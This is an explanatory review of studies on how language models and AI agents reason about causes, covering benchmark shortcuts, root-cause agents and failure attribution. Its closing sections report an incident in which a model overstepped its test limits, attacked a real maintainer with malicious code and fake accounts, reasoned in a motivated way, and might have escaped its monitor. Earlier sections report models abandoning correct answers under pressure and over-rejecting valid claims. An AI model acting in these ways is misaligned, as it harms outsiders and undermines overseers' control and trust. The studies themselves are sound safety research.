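*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test with more than 200,000 questions. Each question lists the correlations among up to six variables, states that no other variables are involved, and asks whether a causal claim follows.

Suppose A and C are each correlated with B but not with each other. If B caused both, or if one affected the other through B, A and C would be correlated too. So A and C must both cause B, and the claim "A directly causes B" follows. Now suppose that all three are correlated, but A and C are unrelated among cases with the same value of B. Then either A affects C through B, C affects A through B, or B causes both. A directly causes B only in the first case, so the claim does not follow.

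Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, which did little better than guessing. Extra training on such questions helped, but the trained models failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) later improved the results of five models by leading them through a standard procedure step by step. The improvement persisted after renaming and rewording. Some of the early failures therefore occurred because the models didn't apply a known method unless told to.

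Zhijing Jin and other colleagues released CLadder in the same year, a program that generates yes/no questions at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. A typical question describes a causal graph, gives some probabilities, and asks whether an action would make an outcome more likely. Because the program can always produce new questions, a model cannot have just memorized the answers. Its creators concluded that models might still be "far from reasoning reliably about causality", although some ways of prompting them helped. According to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 other evaluations have since used CLadder data, and some of their authors drew much stronger conclusions from high scores.

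### A shortcut through CLadder

To find out what a high CLadder score shows, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and gave them to a range of models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 55.5% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 94.7% correctly when it could reason before answering.

They then trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many decision trees. It received only surface features of each question, such as its length, a few of the percentages in it, and whether it contained words like "increase". It had no information about the causal graph, yet it answered 87% of the questions correctly.

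An invented question shows how this is possible. Suppose the question describes a graph and then says that 15% of patients who do not take a drug have a bad outcome, compared with 30% of those who do. It asks whether taking the drug would increase the chance of a bad outcome. Someone reasoning causally would use the graph to check for confounders. The shortcut has only two steps:

1. Compare the first two percentages. Here the second is larger.
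2. Look at the wording. If the question asks about an increase, answer yes. If it asks about a decrease, answer no.

Clarke and colleagues found that this rule is almost always right for CLadder's questions about average effects, even though some list as many as seven probabilities. But the rule gives the wrong answer for the harmless drug in the earlier hospital example, which has the same figures, 15% and 30%. CLadder must therefore contain very few questions like that one. A program can do well on these intervention questions by treating every association as an effect, which is the mistake an overseer most needs to catch.

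Another group of questions is about two factors that share an effect. The answer is always no when the question is whether one factor affects the other, and always yes when the question is whether one does *not* affect the other. The random forest got all of these right.

Clarke and colleagues next deleted information from the questions. Removing the background conditions and the description of the graph lowered the overall accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities made the questions impossible to work out, but the models still answered about 61% to 71% of them correctly. Yet a trivial change could have a large effect. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

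The researchers suspect that recent models learned such patterns from copies of CLadder questions in their training data. They could not check this for commercial models, so they took four open models that had probably not seen CLadder and trained them on its questions. All four scored between 52% and 64% before this training, above 80% after training on 2,000 questions, and above 94% after 16,000.

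Finally, Clarke and colleagues tried *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,200 yes/no questions about events with made-up names such as "Ziklo". A simple question says that the first event causes the second, the second causes the third, and so on, then asks whether the last event would occur without the first. All the OpenAI models they tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%.

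### Why a bad test does not prove inability

Given these results, a high CLadder score is weak evidence of causal reasoning, because a program that cannot reason about causes scores almost as high. The models may still be able to reason about causes, since the results do not show otherwise.

The deletion experiment is less damaging than it first appears, because removing the graph should make no difference to about a quarter of the questions. These ask only about overall probabilities or correlations, which a solver can calculate from the percentages alone.

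Some of the scores also fit poorly with the idea that models learned the shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.7% on the questions about factors with a shared effect, even when it could reason first. A model that had learned to get the answer from the wording alone would have scored 100%. On 960 counterfactual questions with fixed rules, the random forest scored 48.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 94.0%, so GPT-5.5 either worked out the answers or used patterns that the random forest had missed.

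The CounterBench scores are hard to interpret too, because Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Chen and colleagues saw GPT-4o mini do this on four of their five types of question. GPT-4o scored 52.8% with an ordinary prompt but 75.8% when the prompt told it to extract the causal graph and work through the problem formally. Several models reached nearly 90% with a more elaborate procedure that made them check their steps and backtrack. GPT-5.5 is much newer than GPT-4o, so it could probably do better than chance with similar instructions. However, letting GPT-5.5 reason before giving its one-word answer did not help, so the short format may not fully explain its score.

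Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping test generators private or comparing every model with a simple program trained on the same public data. A hospital could apply both ideas by writing its own questions and including several in which the obvious association gives the wrong answer, like the one about the harmless drug.

### Misreading data and wording

Real causal questions seldom come with a graph. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on simulated datasets containing 15 kinds of statistical trap. In one, age affects both who takes a drug and who recovers, so the drug seems to help patients overall even though it harms both the young and the old. The easiest version of the question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the drug affects recovery.

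The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 41% of the available points, or 43% when it could write and run code. Without code, its score fell from 61% on the easiest versions to 18% on the hardest. With code, it fell from 57% to 33%. The scores measure the quality of an analysis, so 43% does not mean that 57% of the conclusions were wrong. All ten models are now old, but the results still suggest that it is sensible for an overseer to name the suspected confounders and ask for an analysis in code. But using code lowered the score of one small model, Mistral-7B, from 14% to 8%, partly because its programs often failed.

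Du and colleagues also tested whether a name could override the data. They gave three models data on a drink that either improved or damaged health, and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, the same score it would have got by ignoring the data. An overseer can check for this by replacing a drug's name with a neutral label and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

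Models can also infer causes from data that contain no association. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted an experiment that psychologists use on people. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. For example, 20 of 50 treated patients might recover, along with 20 of 50 untreated ones. The models rated the treatment from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective). The average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

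Carro and colleagues point out that models may avoid extreme numbers such as 0, and that they had no human results for a fair comparison. A rating of 33 may therefore overstate the model's confidence in the treatment, but a rating of 76 is harder to explain this way. These models date from 2024, but with any model, an overseer can guard against this mistake by first asking for the four counts: treated and recovered, treated and not recovered, and the same two for untreated patients. If the recovery rates are equal, the list gives no reason to think the treatment works.

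A question's wording can mislead a model even when the question includes no data. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) wrote pairs of similar questions with opposite answers for *CausalFlip*. For example, the answer to "Will the increase of umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season?" is no, while the answer to "Will monsoon season cause the increase of umbrella sales and traffic jams?" is yes. They trained a model on one question from each pair and tested it on the other, so a model that relied on similar wording would get the second one wrong.

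On questions about confounders, Llama-3.2-3B scored 52% when trained only on final answers and 89% when also trained on written reasoning steps. The score fell to 70% when the researchers put irrelevant text before the reasoning steps. They tested only this model, which is tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't show what leading models can do. The method is still useful, because anyone can write a few pairs of questions and check whether a model's answers change when they should.

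### Pressure, caveats and too much caution

Overseers often reply to an AI's answers, and their replies may influence its conclusions. Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 304 cases in *CausalT5k*. After a model answered, they expressed disagreement and recorded whether it changed its answer.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% |
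| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% |

After an objection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned three quarters of its correct answers. GPT-3.5 improved, because it corrected all of its wrong answers and abandoned only a fifth of its correct ones. A model's first score therefore does not predict how it will respond to an objection. Newer versions may respond differently. An overseer who doubts any model's conclusion will learn more by asking for the evidence against it than by saying it is wrong.

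The benchmark also measures *causal caution*, which means declining to name a cause when the evidence does not support one, and saying why. In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores but also more experience. To get credit, a model has to point out that experience could explain the better scores and ask, for example, whether anyone assigned the balls at random to players of similar skill. It gets no credit for just saying that more research is needed.

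In a test of 1,000 flawed claims, five older models noticed the flaw 77% to 91% of the time. But in about half of all cases, a model noticed the flaw and then gave a final answer that ignored it. For example, it might write that a result could be confounded and still endorse the causal claim. An overseer should therefore check whether the conclusion of an AI's report takes the report's own caveats into account.

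It is hard to say how common this failure is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed this way in 55% of these cases, but it accepted a tempting false causal claim in only 1.5% of a separate set of 1,360 cases. Geng and colleagues also scored the two sets differently.

Models can also be too cautious about causal claims. In 100 cases divided between valid and invalid causal claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected every invalid claim but accepted only 60% of the valid ones, which included conclusions from randomized trials. GPT-5.2 also rejected every invalid claim and accepted 90% of the valid ones. A hospital that tested its model only on invalid claims would not learn how often it rejects valid ones, and might ignore good evidence that a drug is dangerous.

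The errors that language models make on causal questions may vary by model family. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reviews studies in which GPT models found causal links in text that contained none, while Qwen models answered that there was too little information even when the text contained enough. One suggested reason for the GPT models' error is that people often write that one event led to another but rarely write that two events were unrelated.

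### Are intervention questions harder?

If models made more mistakes about interventions than about associations, overseers would have a direct reason to hold causal conclusions to a higher standard. Two of the tests allow this comparison. The CLadder figures in the table below are averages across the question types that Clarke and colleagues assign to each level.

| | Lowest level | Intervention | Counterfactual |
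|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder: GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| CLadder: random forest | 93% | 95% | 72% |
| METER: Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 82% | 73% |
| METER: people | 96% | 93% | 91% |

On CLadder, GPT-5.5 did about equally well on association and intervention questions. This is only weak evidence that the two are equally easy for it, because the random forest did well on both without reasoning about causes. If a model can answer most of the intervention questions using shortcuts, its score doesn't show whether it would struggle without them.

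*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a better comparison because it uses the same texts at every level, so differences between the texts cannot explain differences in scores between the levels. It has three multiple-choice questions, one per level, about each of 4,145 short texts. The lowest-level question is about a cause or effect that the text already states or implies. For example, a medical record might say that a blocked artery caused a patient's poor blood supply to the heart. The intervention question might then be what clearing the artery would do, and the counterfactual question whether finding the blockage earlier would have limited the damage.

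The texts describe causes, so even the lowest level here is not pure association. But reporting that a text names a cause is still a detection, because an overseer can check it by reading the text. Gemini 3 Pro got 6.5% of the lowest-level questions wrong, compared with 18% of the intervention questions and 27% of the counterfactual ones. GPT-5's results were almost the same.

Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 12 points from the lowest level to intervention, while people's scores fell by only 3. Unclear questions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, though the higher-level questions may be harder or less clear. Another Gemini model drafted them, along with the expected answers, and people then edited them. A few worked examples in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's intervention score to 85%, still well below the human score.

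The kinds of mistake also changed. When Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, got a lowest-level question wrong, it most often chose a fact that was in the text but irrelevant. For example, if a text described a car crashing on Main Street because its brakes failed, the model might give the street as the cause. On counterfactual questions, half of its errors were claims that the text did not support, and another quarter contradicted the text or the question. An overseer who asks about an intervention can therefore ask the model to quote the sentences that support each step of its prediction.

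Open-ended questions leave even more room for unsupported steps. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked models 220 such questions about what would follow from a change to the world, and mapped each answer as a chain of causes. The chains often had gaps or drifted from the original premise, although the answers read fluently.

METER thus gives some support for checking predictions about interventions more carefully than reports of a text's contents, but it doesn't establish how much less to trust causal conclusions in general. Its texts come mostly from Wikipedia and news, as Zhao and colleagues note, and a model's error rate on hospital records or server logs could be quite different. Developers have also released stronger models since the test.

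### Causal knowledge or causal parrots?

Researchers disagree about how language models arrive at correct causal answers. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues argued in 2023 that the models learn useful causal knowledge from text. According to Du and colleagues' summary of that work, models could infer causal relationships from variable names alone, and did so better than traditional statistical methods.

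The best argument for this view is that variable names carry information that the numbers lack. A table of altitudes and temperatures may not reveal which affects the other, but anyone who has read about mountains knows that altitude affects temperature. Causal inference requires assumptions from outside the data, and a model trained on millions of papers can suggest some. Kıcıman and colleagues also reported strong results on counterfactual questions. Zhao and colleagues object that the test was simple, since each question typically changed a single fact in a short scenario.

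Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept in *Causal Parrots* that language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly, but deny that the models understand causes. They begin with the theorem that observational data alone cannot in general settle causal questions. Text seems to offer a way around this limit, because it contains statements of causal facts that people have already established. A model can learn which causal statements tend to appear together and repeat the right one, without learning anything from measurements of the world.

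Their strongest point is that a model that learns from true statements about causes will learn from false ones in the same way, which would explain why it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On this view, models should do best on well-known causes and worst on new ones, and should rely on familiar names over unfamiliar data. The HealthPlus experiment fits that prediction. However, CLadder found that replacing ordinary nouns with nonsense words barely changed the scores. Repeating familiar facts cannot explain this, although the shortcuts that Clarke and colleagues found might.

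The two camps disagree less about practice than the word "parrot" suggests. Zečević and colleagues themselves count a model as causal on a question if it gives the right causal fact, wherever that fact came from. An overseer who wants to know whether smoking causes cancer can use a recited answer if the evidence behind it is sound. But if a hospital has just noticed an association that nobody has studied, the model has no reliable answer to recite. The experiments in both papers are too old to show how well current models handle such a case.

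Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that language models should never decide whether a causal relationship exists or which way it runs, and that researchers should not feed a model's opinions into a statistical program as prior knowledge. They would use a model only to speed up the program's search through possible causal graphs, and would choose the graph by a statistical score calculated from the data. In their experiments, this approach worked better than both traditional methods and existing methods that used language models.

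One of their arguments is that language models predict each word from all the words before it, while a causal graph connects each event only to its direct causes. Suppose that rain makes the ground wet and wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people will walk, but a language model still takes the word "rain" into account. This argument is weak because any sequence of words can be broken down this way, as the paper acknowledges, and because a model could learn to give "rain" no weight once it has read that the ground is wet.

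A better argument is that a model's mistaken claim, used as background knowledge, may send a statistical program's search in the wrong direction and produce a result that looks more objective than it is. Wu and colleagues also found that researchers can inflate a model's apparent success by including parts of the correct answer in the prompt.

Their rule has a drawback when several causal graphs fit the data equally well, as in the hospital example, because the statistical score does not distinguish between them. A model that has read the hospital's protocol might be able to identify whether severity came before the drug. The overseer could let the model propose that arrow in the graph if it cites the relevant page of the protocol, and then read the page before accepting the arrow.

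## How well AI agents investigate causes

Tests that supply all the evidence leave out much of the work of finding a cause. When a greenhouse loses yield or a website goes down, someone has to choose what to measure, what to change, and when to stop investigating. AI agents now make these choices too, and an overseer who sees only an agent's final report cannot tell whether it chose well.

### A greenhouse with a hidden fault

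*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated production systems such as greenhouses, data centers and clinical wards. Something has gone wrong in each system, and the agent has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. A hidden structural causal model determines the result of each experiment.

In one greenhouse, yield has fallen because the irrigation runs 12.1 times a day instead of the best setting, 25.6. The plants can't take up a nutrient, which damages their leaves. The agent gets a report of the situation and a list of about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Some controls, called levers, act on the cause. Others only relieve the symptoms, do harm, or do nothing. Soil moisture and leaf temperature correlate with yield, but only because of a confounder, the planting group.

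The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any of the controls to chosen values on a fresh batch of 400. It can also run code on the data. At the end it recommends a fix, and the researchers simulate that fix to measure how much of the possible improvement it achieves. The best irrigation setting raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square meter per week, an improvement of 350 grams. A fix that raised the yield to 900 would achieve 210 of those 350 grams, or 60%. To pass, a fix must achieve at least 90%, which here means a yield of about 1,005.

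The agent must also explain the fault by naming a signal that tracks the hidden cause (here, dead patches on the leaves), listing the signals that correlate with the outcome only through confounding, and stating whether raising each lever helps or harms. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if the fix passes and the explanation scores at least 80%.

GPT-6 Astra's answers passed both checks in 43% of the 54 systems, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every model with downloadable weights scored below 4%, and the lowest score was 0%.

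The same models did far better when someone else posed the causal question. In a companion test, Chen and colleagues asked agents yes/no questions, such as whether one named factor affects another, and let them collect data before answering. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% in at least one version of the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 50 questions correctly when it could write code.

The systems in the companion test also have no hidden factors, and their variables take only a few fixed values, so the agent has no dose to search for. The gap between the two tests therefore does not measure the value of a well-posed question alone. Still, an overseer who can narrow "what is wrong with the greenhouse?" to "does irrigation affect yield?" probably makes the agent's job much easier.

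### Where the investigations stop

The simulator can grade every experiment an agent runs as if it were the final recommendation, so Chen and colleagues could trace how far each investigation got. The table gives the percentage of investigations that reached each stage in each model's first run.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a true lever on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 55% |
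| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Ran a fix that works | 50% | 44% | 39% | 20% |
| Recommended a fix that works | 50% | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Also explained the fault correctly | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% |

The two GPT-6 models nearly always tested a control that truly affected the outcome, but in about half of their investigations they never found the right dose or combination. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, by not isolating such a control or by not trying it in the direction that helps. In some systems, the correlation in the records is the opposite of the causal effect, so an agent that trusts it will turn the control down when it should turn it up.

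Across all 12 models, only 20% of investigations ended with a recommendation that worked, but agents that had tested a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. An overseer should therefore ask to see the experiment in which the agent tested the recommended fix at the recommended dose, including what happened to the outcome.

Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. A wrong explanation could mislead a grower later, even if the fix works. For example, if the agent had wrongly named soil moisture as the sign of the fault, the grower would watch the soil and might miss the dead patches when the problem returned. A successful repair is good evidence that the repair works but weaker evidence that the agent's explanation is correct.

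### A short script does nearly as well

Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple script to do the same job. It takes one set of measurements, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and searches for the best dose of the one or two that helped most. It fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, the best agent. Choosing controls and doses at random fixed 13%.

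The script starts from correlations but tests each one with an experiment, which is why it succeeds much more often than its crude first step would suggest. However, it does not explain the fault well. It also had an advantage over the agents because it kept all its data in memory. The agents saw only their latest result and their own notes, although they could run code on the stored data.

Poor record-keeping accounts for some of the agents' failures. When the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra the full history of its investigation, the share of its answers that passed both checks rose from 41% to 56%. GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve. Its pass rate also varied a lot by chance, at 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same systems. An overseer therefore learns little about an agent's success rate from seeing it succeed once.

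These results may not hold for real systems. Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random, so irrigation might be the cause in one simulated greenhouse and do nothing in another. This is a good way to test whether agents can learn from experiments, because background knowledge could not help them. Agents might do better in a real greenhouse, where they could use the plant science they have read about. They might also do worse, because real systems, unlike the simulated ones, change over time and have faulty sensors.

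### Faults with two causes

Some kinds of fault defeated nearly every agent. The table gives the percentage of systems that each model fixed, whatever its explanation.

| The difficulty | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| The correlation points the wrong way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
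| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The 6% figures each represent one success in 18 attempts. Agents facing two independent causes rarely recommended fixes for both. In the last kind of system, Claude Opus 5.5 three times worked out exactly whom to treat, but each time it left out the fix for the other cause. The script fixed none of the systems in the bottom two rows. When an agent reports that it has found *the* cause of a loss, an overseer can ask how much of the loss would remain after the fix, and if half would remain, the investigation isn't finished.

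People also find it hard to identify causes that work only in combination. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and language models a simulated machine and four objects. Two of the objects could switch the machine on, either individually (the "any" rule) or only together (the "all" rule). The 16 possible sets of objects and two rules gave 32 hypotheses to choose from.

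The "any" rule is easy to discover because seeing one object light up the machine alone rules out many possibilities. Under the "all" rule, if the machine lights up with two objects on it, one of them might still have been enough. Among adults who chose their own tests, 48 of 51 found both the objects and the rule in the "any" version, and 34 of 51 did so in the "all" version. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, succeeding in all 24 "any" trials and 22 of 24 "all" trials. Other models struggled with the "all" rule. DeepSeek's reasoning model, for example, solved every "any" trial but only 8 of the 24 "all" trials. *ACED* used newer models and much larger systems, so GPT-5's success here does not contradict the failures there.

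Samiei and colleagues also had some adults watch another person's tests instead of running their own. In the "all" version, 45% of the watchers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who ran their own tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% identified the right objects. An overseer who reads an agent's log of experiments is in a position much like the watchers'. It may help the overseer to choose one more experiment, predict the result, and have the agent run it.

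### Findings and interpretations in an AI scientist's reports

The closest available comparison of how often agents make mistakes about causes and about patterns in real data comes from Kosmos. This AI system analyzes a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes scientific reports. In *Kosmos* (2025), the system's developers, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it cited.

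| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |

In one project, Kosmos detected changes accurately but drew a conclusion that its data could not establish. Researchers had cooled the brains of mice, which protected them from injury, and measured the chemicals in the tissue. Kosmos found that certain building blocks of DNA and RNA had become scarcer while the products made from them had become more plentiful. Its measurements of the largest changes matched the human team's almost perfectly. It then concluded that the cooled brains were recycling old material instead of making new material. As Mitchener and colleagues point out, the data could not rule out new production because they showed only the amounts present at one moment, not how fast the brain made or used anything.

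The pattern in the table fits the idea that causal conclusions should be checked more, but interpretation is only a rough proxy for causation. An interpretation may be only a claim that a result agrees with earlier work, and a data analysis can have a causal conclusion. For example, Kosmos used genetic data to argue that an enzyme in the blood may reduce scarring of the heart. The experts could also mark a statement as accurate if they reproduced it, and a confounded association can often be reproduced.

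The sample was also small. The percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. The system dates from 2025, and newer systems may interpret their findings better.

### Finding what broke a computer system

*Root cause analysis* is the search for the original fault behind a failure. It is difficult in large online services because faults spread. If a database's disk fills up, the web server that depends on it starts reporting errors, and engineers may notice those errors first.

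OpenRCA is a collection of 335 software failures from a telecom company, a bank and an online market, with more than 523 million lines of records. An agent has to name the faulty component, the time the fault began and its cause. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran five models on all 335 failures. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 12.5% completely right, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4, got 3.9%.

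They then looked for the mistakes in all 1,675 runs, using an AI system to classify them and people to verify each classification. Many runs contained several:

- In 71% of runs, the agent misinterpreted what the data meant.
- In 64%, it skipped a relevant component or measurement.
- In 40%, it took a symptom for the cause, usually by blaming the first anomaly it found.

Only the last of these mistakes is specifically causal. Misreading a measurement is closer to a failed detection, so an overseer can catch some wrong diagnoses by checking the numbers the agent cites against the records.

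Better instructions helped little. When Kim and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to write down a hypothesis for each type of measurement, it looked at more of the data but still misinterpreted it. When they warned it about the common mistakes, it mentioned the warnings in its reasoning but still made the same mistakes. They attribute the failures to the agent's design, which all five models shared, because the models failed in similar ways.

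Agents may also misdiagnose failures because they don't know which measurements point to which faults. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, gave GPT-5.2 the same prepared evidence each time and varied what else it received. On one part of the online market, it fully solved 11 of 78 failures, or 14%. They then gave an agent failures from a different part of the market, along with the correct answers, and had it write rules linking measurements to faults. With those rules, GPT-5.2 solved 28 of the 78, or 36%. Rules written without looking at the evidence from past failures raised the score only to 19%.

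Gopal and Krishnan also report that another recent system scored 34% to 47% on OpenRCA with a rulebook and 10% to 16% without it. Both results fit the earlier point that causal conclusions need information outside the data at hand. A company that wants useful diagnoses from an AI agent should give it the confirmed causes of past failures. Even with the added information, more than half of the diagnoses on these tests were at least partly wrong.

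An agent may also give a correct answer without enough evidence for it. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that *OpenRCA 2.0*, a later version of the benchmark, found a large share of correct diagnoses to be unsupported by the evidence the agent had gathered. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes three investigations in which the agent named the right component and cause but scored zero on evidence collection. An overseer who grades only the agent's answers will count these as successes, and may trust its later guesses as a result.

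### Blame in a team of agents

The system that fails may itself consist of AI agents. Suppose one agent writes down the wrong population for a city at step 3, a second, fact-checking agent approves it at step 5, and a third gives the wrong final answer at step 9. An investigator then has to decide which step caused the failure.

The failure appears in the final answer but may have begun earlier, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. *ReCast* (2026) uses a counterfactual test, in which one step is replaced with a correct one and everything after it is rerun. The root cause is the earliest step whose replacement lets the team succeed, which here is step 3. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame step 5, because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed to do its job.

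Both answers are right, since correcting either step would have prevented the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several reasonable explanations and that a diagnosis should list them. When no single correction is enough, *DCFA* (2026) picks the step whose correction would help most. An overseer who asks for a single culprit should say what the answer is for. For example, someone who wants to improve the fact-checker needs to know about step 5 even if step 3 came first.

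AI models are not yet good at finding the cause of a failure, whichever definition of cause is used. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 failed runs and had experts label the responsible agent and step. With the full record of a run, an AI investigator named the right agent 66% of the time but the right step only 30% of the time. Letting it rerun the system to test its hypotheses raised its accuracy on steps to 33%. When it could see only the agents' outputs and not their inputs, it found the right step 17% of the time. The experts also disagreed at first about some runs, more often about the step than about the agent.

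Rerunning once is a weak test, because language models' answers vary from run to run. Suppose a team that failed would succeed 30% of the time if rerun without changes. An investigator who makes a useless change to each of ten steps, and reruns the team once after each change, has a 97% chance of seeing at least one success. To show that a step mattered, the investigator needs many reruns with the change and many without it.

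### Replaying an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used reruns to investigate a serious incident. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network but also had access to the real internet. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed in 9 of 43 runs.

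In its written reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", which suggested that it attacked them because it took them for simulated characters in the exercise. If so, better evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this prediction in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. In separate copies, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

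After about four additions of information, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked in every run when given all 16. Adding an explicit section telling it not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had been better informed. The model's statements about simulated people may still have played a part. While working, it often kept writing that its target was simulated, whatever it answered when asked separately. The researchers could edit the information the model received, but they couldn't directly set what it concluded.

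Järviniemi and colleagues propose that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", favoring conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file is not evidence either way. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would be surprising if the model were merely careless. They suspect that its training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked details of the training and call their evidence for this indirect.

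Among newer models run in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Opus 5.5's lower attack rate in these scenarios is a detection, while the claim that it would also attack less in real use is a causal conclusion. An obvious rival explanation for the lower rate is that the newer Claude models suspected far more often that someone was testing their behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently separate this from a real improvement.

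### A model's explanation of itself

After an incident like this, an overseer will naturally ask the model why it acted that way. An answer such as "I attacked because I thought the target was simulated" is a causal conclusion about a single case, so it is also a counterfactual claim about what the model would have done if it had thought the target was real. The model may be no better able than an outside investigator to know whether that claim is true.

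The replay does not give an accuracy rate for such explanations, but it gives reasons to doubt them. In one experiment, six of the seven models often went ahead with the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models. With either question, an overseer who relied on Mythos 5's answers to predict its behavior would often have been wrong.

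Reading a model's reasoning while it works is more informative than asking it afterward, but the reasoning has gaps. Models that attacked mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, the reasoning does not explain why the risk did not stop them. Invalid reasons can also mislead an overseer who relies on a monitoring program. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Anthropic found that the model in that incident showed the same tendency to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

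These accounts are still useful because they suggest what to test. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 attempted a delivery in the 100 scenarios, but GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, while Claude Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If GPT-5.5's stated reason is the real one, it should attack more often when researchers remove those obstacles in a simulation.

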